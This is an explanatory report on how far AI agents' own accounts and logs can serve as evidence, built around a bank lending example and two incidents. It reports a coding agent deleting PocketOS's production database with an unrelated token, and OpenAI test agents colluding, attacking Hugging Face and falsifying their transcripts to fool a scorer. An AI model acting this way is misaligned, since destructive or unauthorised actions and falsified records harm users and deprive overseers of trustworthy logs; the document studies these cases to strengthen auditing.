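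The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already provides a narrower privilege. A lender can keep the results of a "self-test" for discrimination private if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. The test must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files, and the lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its defence. A trial with invented applicants would probably qualify, but the agent's verdicts on real applicants would not, because they are already in the loan files. This seems a better balance than a general privilege because it encourages the bank to look for faults without hiding the records of people it may have harmed.

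Prosecutors can also reward companies for coming forward. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes a March 2026 policy that covers nearly all white-collar crime except antitrust offences. Under the policy, the Department of Justice will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. This gives companies a reason to keep their adverse reports and read them promptly, since they cannot report misconduct they have not found.

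## What have models' own accounts been worth in incident investigations?

Models' own accounts have given investigators useful leads, admissions that other records confirmed, and the best available evidence of why agents acted as they did. They have been much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong. In April 2026 the founder of a small software company asked an agent why it had deleted his database and published its answer. That summer three researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts to find out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

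### The agent that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on, on 24 April. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes, when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It found a token, a stored key that lets software give commands, in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell Railway, which hosted the database, to delete a storage volume.

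In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes asking the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane called this a confession, but it was an ordinary reply to an angry customer, without the separate reward for honesty that OpenAI has tested.

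Most of what matters about the deletion does not depend on that reply.

| Question | Evidence apart from the reply | What the reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The command, and Railway's confirmation that it carried it out | Agreement |
| When, and how fast? | 24 April, in nine seconds by Crane's account | Nothing |
| What allowed it? | A token with access to the whole account | Nothing |
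| Had anyone asked for a deletion? | The messages in the session's transcript | A statement that nobody had |
| Had the agent read the documentation? | The actions in the same transcript | A statement that it had not |
| Why did it delete the volume? | Any reasoning trace from before the deletion | A mistaken assumption about staging |

The session's transcript could confirm that Crane had not asked for a deletion and that the agent had not opened Railway's documentation, as the agent stated, because it would include any such message or request. The assumption about staging is harder to check without a reasoning trace from before the deletion.

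### An answer that fits the question

The question "Why did you do it?" prompts an agent to describe its own failings. By then the conversation presumably contained the agent's instructions, its commands and messages from an unhappy customer, and any capable model could have written much the same reply from these. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* warned readers to be careful with details that came from the chatbot.

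Much of the reply is a list of things the agent did not do, such as verifying, checking and reading. After any accident, an investigator can think of many precautions that nobody took. Showing which omission mattered takes more work. An investigator could, for example, give copies of the agent the same task with the documentation already open and count how many still delete the volume.

The agent's claim to have violated every principle also goes further than the rule it quoted in support. That rule banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a database volume is not a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than the commands the rule named. This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but Cursor's lawyers could offer a different one.

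An investigator could test how much the question shaped the answer by giving copies of the agent the same transcript with a neutral request, such as "List everything that made this deletion possible, including settings and permissions." If most of the copies wrote about the token instead of their own guesswork, the original reply would be weak evidence about causes. The investigator could also give the transcript to a different model and tell it that it had deleted the volume. If that model apologised just as fully, such an apology would be about equally likely whether or not the model had deleted the volume, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

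The bank would have the same problem investigating why the applicant was refused. If an employee asks the lending agent "Why did you discriminate?", it may well apologize for discriminating, whether or not it did.

### What the reply left out

The agent's reply omits the token's excessive permissions, the lack of any delay before deletion, and the state of the backups, each of which contributed at least as much to the damage as the guess did. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of these problems. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent directly by software took effect immediately and could not be undone. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

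Crane and Railway disagree about the rest. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. Crane believed that the deletion had also destroyed the backups, leaving only a copy three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept other backups off-site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported six days after the deletion that PocketOS had its data back.

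The most alarming part of the early story, that all the backups were lost, was wrong. It came from a person reading a screen, and an AI-written summary then spread it further. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports the loss of all the backups as fact.

The agent's reply got a lot of attention. Crane put it in his headline, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quoted it at length. Crane still blamed Railway more than Cursor. But a company with weak access controls could easily find such a reply convenient, because it makes the accident look like one agent's disobedience.

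Railway's repairs suggest that the more useful lessons were about its own safeguards. It now delays all deletions for 48 hours, however they are requested, delays the deletion of backups as well, and plans to make clearer what each token can do. The delay would have saved the database regardless of why the agent tried to delete it.

Suppose a car rental firm sued PocketOS for the lost bookings. PocketOS could use the reply to show that it had given its agent rules to follow. The rental firm could answer that almost nothing except written rules protected the data, and that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Crane concedes much of this when he calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". A court that expects a proper system, as the Canadian Supreme Court did of Sault Ste. Marie, would probably ask why nothing enforced the rules.

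### Six days inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face gave investigators far more material. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

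On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators could answer seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not public, except a general description of the terms. It paid no fee but supplied credits for using its models, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

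The investigators began their first two-day visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more along with the full record of the agents' messages. On a second two-day visit in early August, they realised they were still missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simple search to find nearly every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

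The larger set of records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in some of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report based on the first two visits would have been honest but wrong on an important point, so anyone relying on such a report should ask who picked the records and how.

### Checking transcripts against messages

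When an agent posts a message to the board, its transcript should also record the action. The investigators therefore picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment when each one was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages, traced six more to a likely author without finding the action, and could not trace the remaining one.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The gap exists because many transcripts were missing parts, often where an agent's computing environment had restarted. These figures can't be very precise with a sample of 100 messages, since even if 99 have a known author, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

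The method can reveal a message that has no transcript, but not an action the agent never posted about or a conversation held elsewhere. The investigators found signs of such conversations and judged them to be a small minority. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, although a company trying to hide an event would have had to remove it consistently from both.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified small entries, so the record of an action or its result did not match what had happened. All the falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledge that a good enough falsification might be undetectable. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. No such scorer existed, and the agents could have passed by handing in answers they had already worked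 out.

This should worry a company that treats transcripts as event logs, because an agent that can change what the surrounding software records is partly writing its own log. The message board was available as a second source partly by luck, since nobody at OpenAI had set it up as a record. Agents had also gained control of the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out, which is a strong argument for keeping records out of an agent's reach.

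The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

### What the reasoning traces added

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the early explanation of the attack was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. Their reasoning traces suggested that the scorer was more often the main motive. The investigators had an AI agent classify the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other agents' attempts were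 the main motive for about 30. Nobody had time to check these classifications in detail.

Other evidence makes this finding believable. The agents had found a general way to produce the answers within hours, long before the attack, so they had little need to steal them. In their messages, they assigned one another research on the scorer, and some sacrificed their own runs to learn how it worked. An investigator with only event logs would have seen a break-in and copied data, and would naturally have guessed that the agents were stealing the answers. The logs could not easily have shown that the agents were worried about a scorer that did not exist.

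The agents' motive also affects which precautions make sense. Since they were mostly trying to get past a scorer, OpenAI would do more good by removing impossible tasks and watching for agents that look for ways to cheat. Hiding the answers better would have been a good remedy if the answers had been the agents' goal.

The traces also contain admissions. One agent wrote during the attack, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. Such statements are stronger evidence than the PocketOS agent's reply, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do and nobody had asked for an explanation. They make it hard to argue that the agents mistook the attack for part of the test.

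The investigators looked for evidence that agents that falsified records of their actions had also falsified their reasoning, and found none. They do not know why, but suggest that the agents may have learned that scorers ignore reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. This explanation fits the results on confessions, where the model was more honest in text that could not affect the reward for its answer.

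Omissions from the traces are harder to interpret. The investigators found only weak and rare signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, but this finding depends on the agents having written down any wish to hide, and the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out things that influenced them. The investigators also found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. The lack of alerts is fairly well established, since an alert would have been an action as well as a thought.

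### When a participant analyses the evidence

Three researchers investigating the attack could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers warned that this could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

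Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

More troublingly, the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first analysis agent might have exaggerated how bad the behaviour was.

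Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They point out that GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, and that reading about this might encourage it to do so again. This danger differs from the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. That leniency mostly disappeared when a model saw its work in a new conversation, whereas the analysis agents made excuses even though they were reading old transcripts afresh.

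A bias in the agents' favour weakens the report's reassuring findings more than its damaging ones. If a biased reader reports that at least 96 agents falsified records, the true number is unlikely to be much lower, especially since people can look at the examples. In fact, the investigators found cases that their search had missed. If the same reader reports almost no attempts to deceive people, the bias could be the reason. The reassuring findings therefore need more outside support, as do an agent's own reports of no problems.

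The investigators checked what they could by hand and adjusted their instructions when they found errors. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that without AI the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. A model from another company could have reduced the risk of collusion, but it would have made its own mistakes.

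### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI chose the questions and dates, could remove passages, and could decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some said no other industry would call such a report independent. METR itself had recently described what a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's summary allows a comparison.

| What METR had asked for | What the investigators got |
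|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for the origins of the behaviour | Nothing, because this was outside the agreed questions |
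| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with some writing elsewhere |

The lack of access to the model is probably the most serious gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The PocketOS case suggests that asking the model for an explanation would have achieved little. But investigators could have tested the explanation drawn from the traces by running the model again under different conditions. For instance, they could have told the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts and checked whether they still attacked.

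OpenAI also allowed the investigators to quote only thirty of the more than one hundred passages of original reasoning in their private report. The investigators paraphrased others, so readers have to trust their wording in places where the exact words matter.

The investigators defend the exercise and call the result an excellent precedent. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI twice invited them back when they complained of gaps, its staff answered questions openly, and the investigators published findings that embarrassed the company. To their credit, they also admit that they considered how a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission confirms part of the critics' case.

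According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account, so their report does not verify it.

OpenAI has cited the independent report in its response to California's lawsuit, but the report gives limited support to a claim of due diligence. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. Commissioning the report shows some care after the attack, but whether the company took care beforehand depends on other facts, some of which the report mentions in passing. Agents had already taken control of an internal system on 26 June and used it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation.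 OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on 7 July, after some repairs, and a claimant would want to know what the people who approved it had read.

OpenAI had the message record by 20 July. If the EU AI Act's 15-day limit for reporting a serious incident had applied, a first report would have been due by 4 August, before the investigators knew that any transcripts contained false entries.

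### Which uses held up

Models' accounts have worked well as leads, because investigators check a lead before relying on it. The PocketOS agent's remark about staging is a good reason to look at how Railway labels its environments, even if the remark is untrue. The traces helped the investigators choose which parts of an enormous record to read.

Other evidence supported the agents' admissions about what they did and, in the Hugging Face attack, what they knew. Railway's account confirms that the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, and the messages confirm that agents joined the attack. No similar evidence supports the PocketOS agent's explanation of its motive. The explanation of the Hugging Face attack is much better supported because hundreds of agents wrote down their reasons at the time, and their subsequent actions and messages were consistent with those reasons.

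The bank can therefore use its agent's explanation of a refusal as a list of things to test, but it should run its own tests even if the explanation lists nothing.

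## What would make a logged self-assessment stronger evidence?

The most useful additions are a measured error rate and a second check that fails for different reasons from the first. Secure logging also helps, but it protects only the record of what the agent wrote, which may have been false from the start. The bank could make most of these changes itself, but would depend on its provider or on outsiders for a few.

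### Three entries in a protected log

The company can change an ordinary log later, and sometimes the agent can too, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack showed. Suppose the bank's software repeats any check that fails, and one refusal leaves these entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan refused | 0000 | a41f |
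| 2 | "Postcode may stand in for ethnic origin" | a41f | 5b9d |
| 3 | "Checked for prohibited factors: none used" | 5b9d | e903 |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that calculates each log entry's hash from its contents, its number and the previous entry's hash. If someone deletes entry 2, the numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 refers to a hash that is no longer in the log. Rewording entry 2 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one entry 3 refers to.

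A digital signature shows who made an entry. The logging software signs with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The agent must not have the secret key, because it could then sign anything.

Deleting entry 3 would leave two entries that still fit together. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, therefore recommends a marker that closes each sequence. The bank could also delete entry 2, renumber entry 3, and recalculate and re-sign everything. The new chain would pass every test unless someone outside the bank already held the original final hash, e903. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a tamper-evident log within the operator's control still requires readers to trust the operator.

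Hashing log entries cannot reveal that an entry was never written. If the retry software discards an adverse report before it reaches the log, the remaining entries still form a valid hash chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a signed logging system for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

Finding missing entries requires a second record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of approval. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

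The bank has similar records. If its mailing system sent 10,000 refusal letters and the log contains 9,940 checks, 60 refusals went out without a logged check. The model supplier's bill could reveal discarded reports by showing more calls than there are stored reports. With the error rates from the earlier example, repeating each failed check up to twice would take about 11,000 calls for 10,000 stored reports.

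### Three grades of independence

Even when the record is secure, a reader must decide how far to trust the checker. Auditors traditionally treat independence as a matter of people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three things separately. They use "substrate" to mean the technical parts an AI system depends on, including its model, tools and safety filters.

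| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, prompts and tools | The agent, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The company, because it holds the logs |
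| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires | At most a cloud host | The company, but only before an outsider records the hashes |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and separate access to the data | Nobody, unless the secure hardware that vouches for the records fails |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The bank's "none used" scores 0 on each. If the internal audit team ran a second copy of the same model over the provider's logs, the grades would be 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade would still be 0. The suggested minimum for a high-risk system, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call provisional, is 2 on every scale. Two further rules would affect the bank. The middle grade cannot exceed 1 if the provider will not disclose which model the agent uses. A named person with authority to withhold the audit opinion must also sign it.

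Using the lowest of the three grades stops a company from using an impressive auditor to hide a useless check. But as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, a 1 on one scale is not necessarily as bad as a 1 on another, so a court would learn more from all three grades than from the lowest one alone.

The grades also leave out what a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that found it may have read only part of the content at 82 web addresses in its register. It suspected this in 74 cases because its software had stopped at exactly its size limit. The hashes of those readings were correct, but they covered only the part the software had read. A lending agent that reads only the first ten pages of a longer credit file could cause the same problem, so the log should record how much the check examined and what it left out.

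### When two checks miss the same faults

The agent in the earlier example gives a clean report on 95% of sound decisions and 60% of faulty ones, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 6.6%. A second clean report from an equally good check lowers it to 4.2% if the two checks err independently. If the second check repeats every error of the first, the chance stays at 6.6%.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between. If one check misses a share *a* of faults and the other misses a share *b*, Ghanem and Al-Bander give the share that both miss as

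*a* × *b* + *ρ* × √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same faults. In the table, both checks have the agent's error rates, and their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation | Faulty decisions that pass both checks | Chance of a fault after two clean reports |
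|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.2% |
| 0.44 | 47% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 6.6% |

The middle value comes from an experiment cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as roughly two independent votes. They use a second formula, in which *n* judges with a correlation of *ρ* are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Nine judges are worth two if *ρ* is about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones. The judges in the experiment graded text rather than auditing decisions, so 0.44 is only a rough guide for a bank.

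The first formula is ordinary probability, but it is easy to misuse. Two checks can have a correlation of 1 only if they miss the same share of faults. With miss rates of 60% and 10%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.27. Entering 1 gives a joint miss rate of 21%, which is impossible because the better check misses only 10% of faults.

The advice that Ghanem and Al-Bander draw from it rests on a more doubtful assumption, that shared components make some faults invisible to every checker that has those components. If so, with the agent's 60% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, about 40% of faulty decisions would pass any number of such checks. Two independent checks would let 36% through, so they would always be better than checks that share components.

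Suppose instead that no fault is invisible and that faults range smoothly from easy to hard to catch (modeled here with a beta distribution). Any two checks can still have a correlation of 0.44, but four of them would miss about 35% of faulty decisions and ten would miss about 23%. Four correlated checks would beat two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the correlation sets only an upper limit on the share of invisible faults. The bank could find out which assumption fits better by running many checks on refusals it knows to be tainted.

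The figures in their study of whole audits have the same limitation. They calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They derived that result from two values they chose, including a 0.6 probability that the team reports what it finds, and did not measure it in a real audit.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

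The easiest improvement is to have the model rate the work in a new conversation, because models rate work more leniently when they have just done it themselves. This doesn't help catch errors that come from the model's training, because a fresh copy of the model will share them.

Using a different model for the assessment helps with those, though less than one might expect, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are much more likely to share errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, or if they are individually accurate. A bank that buys the two best models may therefore get a less independent check than it expects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and specialised decision models from two other vendors. Using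 more expensive versions of the language models did not remove the problem.

Agreement between models can also completely hide an error they share. If one model approves a refusal and another flags it, an employee knows to review that refusal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect when they are consistent with each other. If both models treat postcode as a harmless measure of risk, neither will flag it.

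The bank would do better with a different kind of check, such as running the resubmission test on every application with the postcode changed. The comparison doesn't rely on a model's opinion. If this test misses 10% of faulty refusals, independently of the agent, and passes every sound one, the chance of a fault after both checks falls to 0.7%. The test would still miss bias based on another detail, such as the applicant's employer.

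### Fixing the question beforehand

A company that can choose the question after seeing the answers can nearly always find one that produces clean reports. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a claim auditable only if the company has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
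- the rule for deciding.

"Our agent does not discriminate" is too vague to check against a log. The bank could instead claim that, for every refusal in March, the agent reached the same decision when the software changed the postcode, as version 3 of its fairness policy required. A single refusal that became an approval would contradict this claim, and supporting it would take a test result for every refusal that month. If some results were missing and the rest showed no change, the verdict would be "undecidable", and the auditor would have to name the missing records. A bank that counted missing results as passes would get a much better score from the same log.

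An auditable claim covers less than the broad assurance it replaces, so readers need to notice what it leaves out. The March claim covers only postcodes, so a bank could satisfy it and still break the law in some other way.

### Error rates and random samples

The bank should publish both the share of faulty refusals that its check misses and the share of sound refusals that it flags, because a check could avoid missing any faulty refusals by flagging every refusal. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report both figures or neither. The bank should also name the model version and the wording of the question, since a change to either can make the figures obsolete.

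To measure these rates, the bank needs faulty refusals that the agent itself produced, and it can find them by resubmitting applications. If changing the postcode turns a refusal into an approval, the refusal is suspect, and the bank can check whether the agent had written "none used". The bank should withhold some of these cases from the provider, which might otherwise train the agent to pass the test.

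Tests use selected cases, so people should also review a random sample of real refusals. If 6.6% of refusals with clean reports are tainted, reviewers who examine 300 of them should find about 20. If they find none, the true share is probably below 1%, provided they can recognise a tainted refusal, which requires the resubmission results. Reviewers should not see the agent's verdict until they have reached their own, and the sample should include some refusals with adverse reports so that they cannot guess the verdict.

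Someone outside the lending department should draw the sample, for the same reason that the Hugging Face investigators needed more than the transcripts OpenAI first selected.

### Showing that somebody acted

Signing the log in the boiler case would have made the unread warning harder to dispute, but just as damaging. For each adverse report, the bank needs to record who opened it, when, what that person checked and what happened to the applicant. The case-management system should create this entry, because an agent can write "escalated to a human" when nobody received anything.

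A signed approval also has limits because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it cannot show what the approver understood. An employee who closes 200 adverse reports in an hour still leaves 200 valid signatures. The bank could detect this from the timestamps, or by occasionally inserting a refusal it knew to be tainted and checking whether the employee caught it.

### Letting outsiders in

The bank cannot get some of the information it needs, including how the developer trained the underlying model and whether the developer rewarded honest reports separately. Two developers have recently given outsiders a closer look.

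Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

An outside reviewer with such access can add to a company's account of itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

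Readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, not only the categories listed in its October announcement. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

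OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A good answer would help anyone who relies on reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, but a bank could not learn from it how often its lending agent misses discrimination.

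Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project under tighter conditions than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment, and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

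Apollo is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An attestation is still the company's word about itself, but it is stronger evidence than a log entry because OpenAI would be accountable for it.

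In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

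A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, all these evaluators score at most 2 for who controls them, because the developers chose them. If a financial supervisor appointed the auditor of a bank's lending agent, that auditor could score a 3.

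### Cost, personal data and sellers

Protected logging need not add much delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event. Human review takes far longer. If each of the 300 sampled refusals took an hour to review, the work would occupy one employee for about two months. That is little work for a bank that makes 100,000 decisions, but it would be a lot for a small lender, which could reasonably review fewer cases and accept a less precise estimate of its error rate.

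Privacy is a more difficult objection, because an outsider can test a decision only if the bank has kept the personal data the agent saw. The design in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each log entry and later erases them, leaving the hashes in place. The chain of hashes still proves that a decision happened and what it was, but nobody can rerun the application. The bank should therefore keep the contents for as long as an applicant can sue, and restrict who may read them. The software should also mix a secret value into the data before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who sees the hash of a postcode can identify the postcode by hashing every one in the country and finding the match.

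Companies that sell verification have an interest in making ordinary logs sound worthless. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the AI Act effectively requires records that a stranger can verify, and directs readers to its author's verification software, Vaara. The code is open, and the technical advice about gaps and independent checking is sound. But Article 12 does not mention signatures, and a bank that buys them has protected its logs against tampering, which may never have been its main problem. A label such as "cryptographically verified" beside "none used" could also mislead a court into thinking that someone had verified the refusal.

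### The loan file, rebuilt

The rebuilt file keeps everything in the original and adds the following.

| Added field | Who or what writes it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry numbers, hashes and signatures | Logging software that the agent cannot reach | Whether anyone changed or removed an entry |
| The final hash of each day | An outside body that receives it that evening | Whether the bank later rewrote the whole log |
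| Number of letters sent and model calls billed | The mailing system and the model's supplier | Whether any checks or reports are missing |
| Model version, exact question and pass mark | The bank, before the month begins | Whether the bank made the check easier after seeing results |
| Every attempt at the check | The software around the agent | Whether a clean report followed an adverse one |
| Documents and pages examined | The same software | How much of the file the verdict covers |
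| Decision with the postcode changed | The bank's test software | Whether the postcode affected this refusal |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | A tester independent of the provider | How much a clean report lowers the chance of a fault |
| Results of the latest random review | Human reviewers | Whether the check performs as well on real refusals |
| Who opened an adverse report, when, and what followed | The case-management system | Whether the bank acted on its warnings |

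The 0.96 score would be stronger evidence if it had its own note on whether it refers to the refusal or to the check, and on how often decisions with that score have turned out to be sound.

When the applicant complains after three weeks, the employee who opens this file will still find "none used". But if the entry for the changed postcode reads "approved", the employee has a specific reason to doubt the refusal, and the applicant's lawyer can ask for the same test on every other refusal from her neighbourhood.
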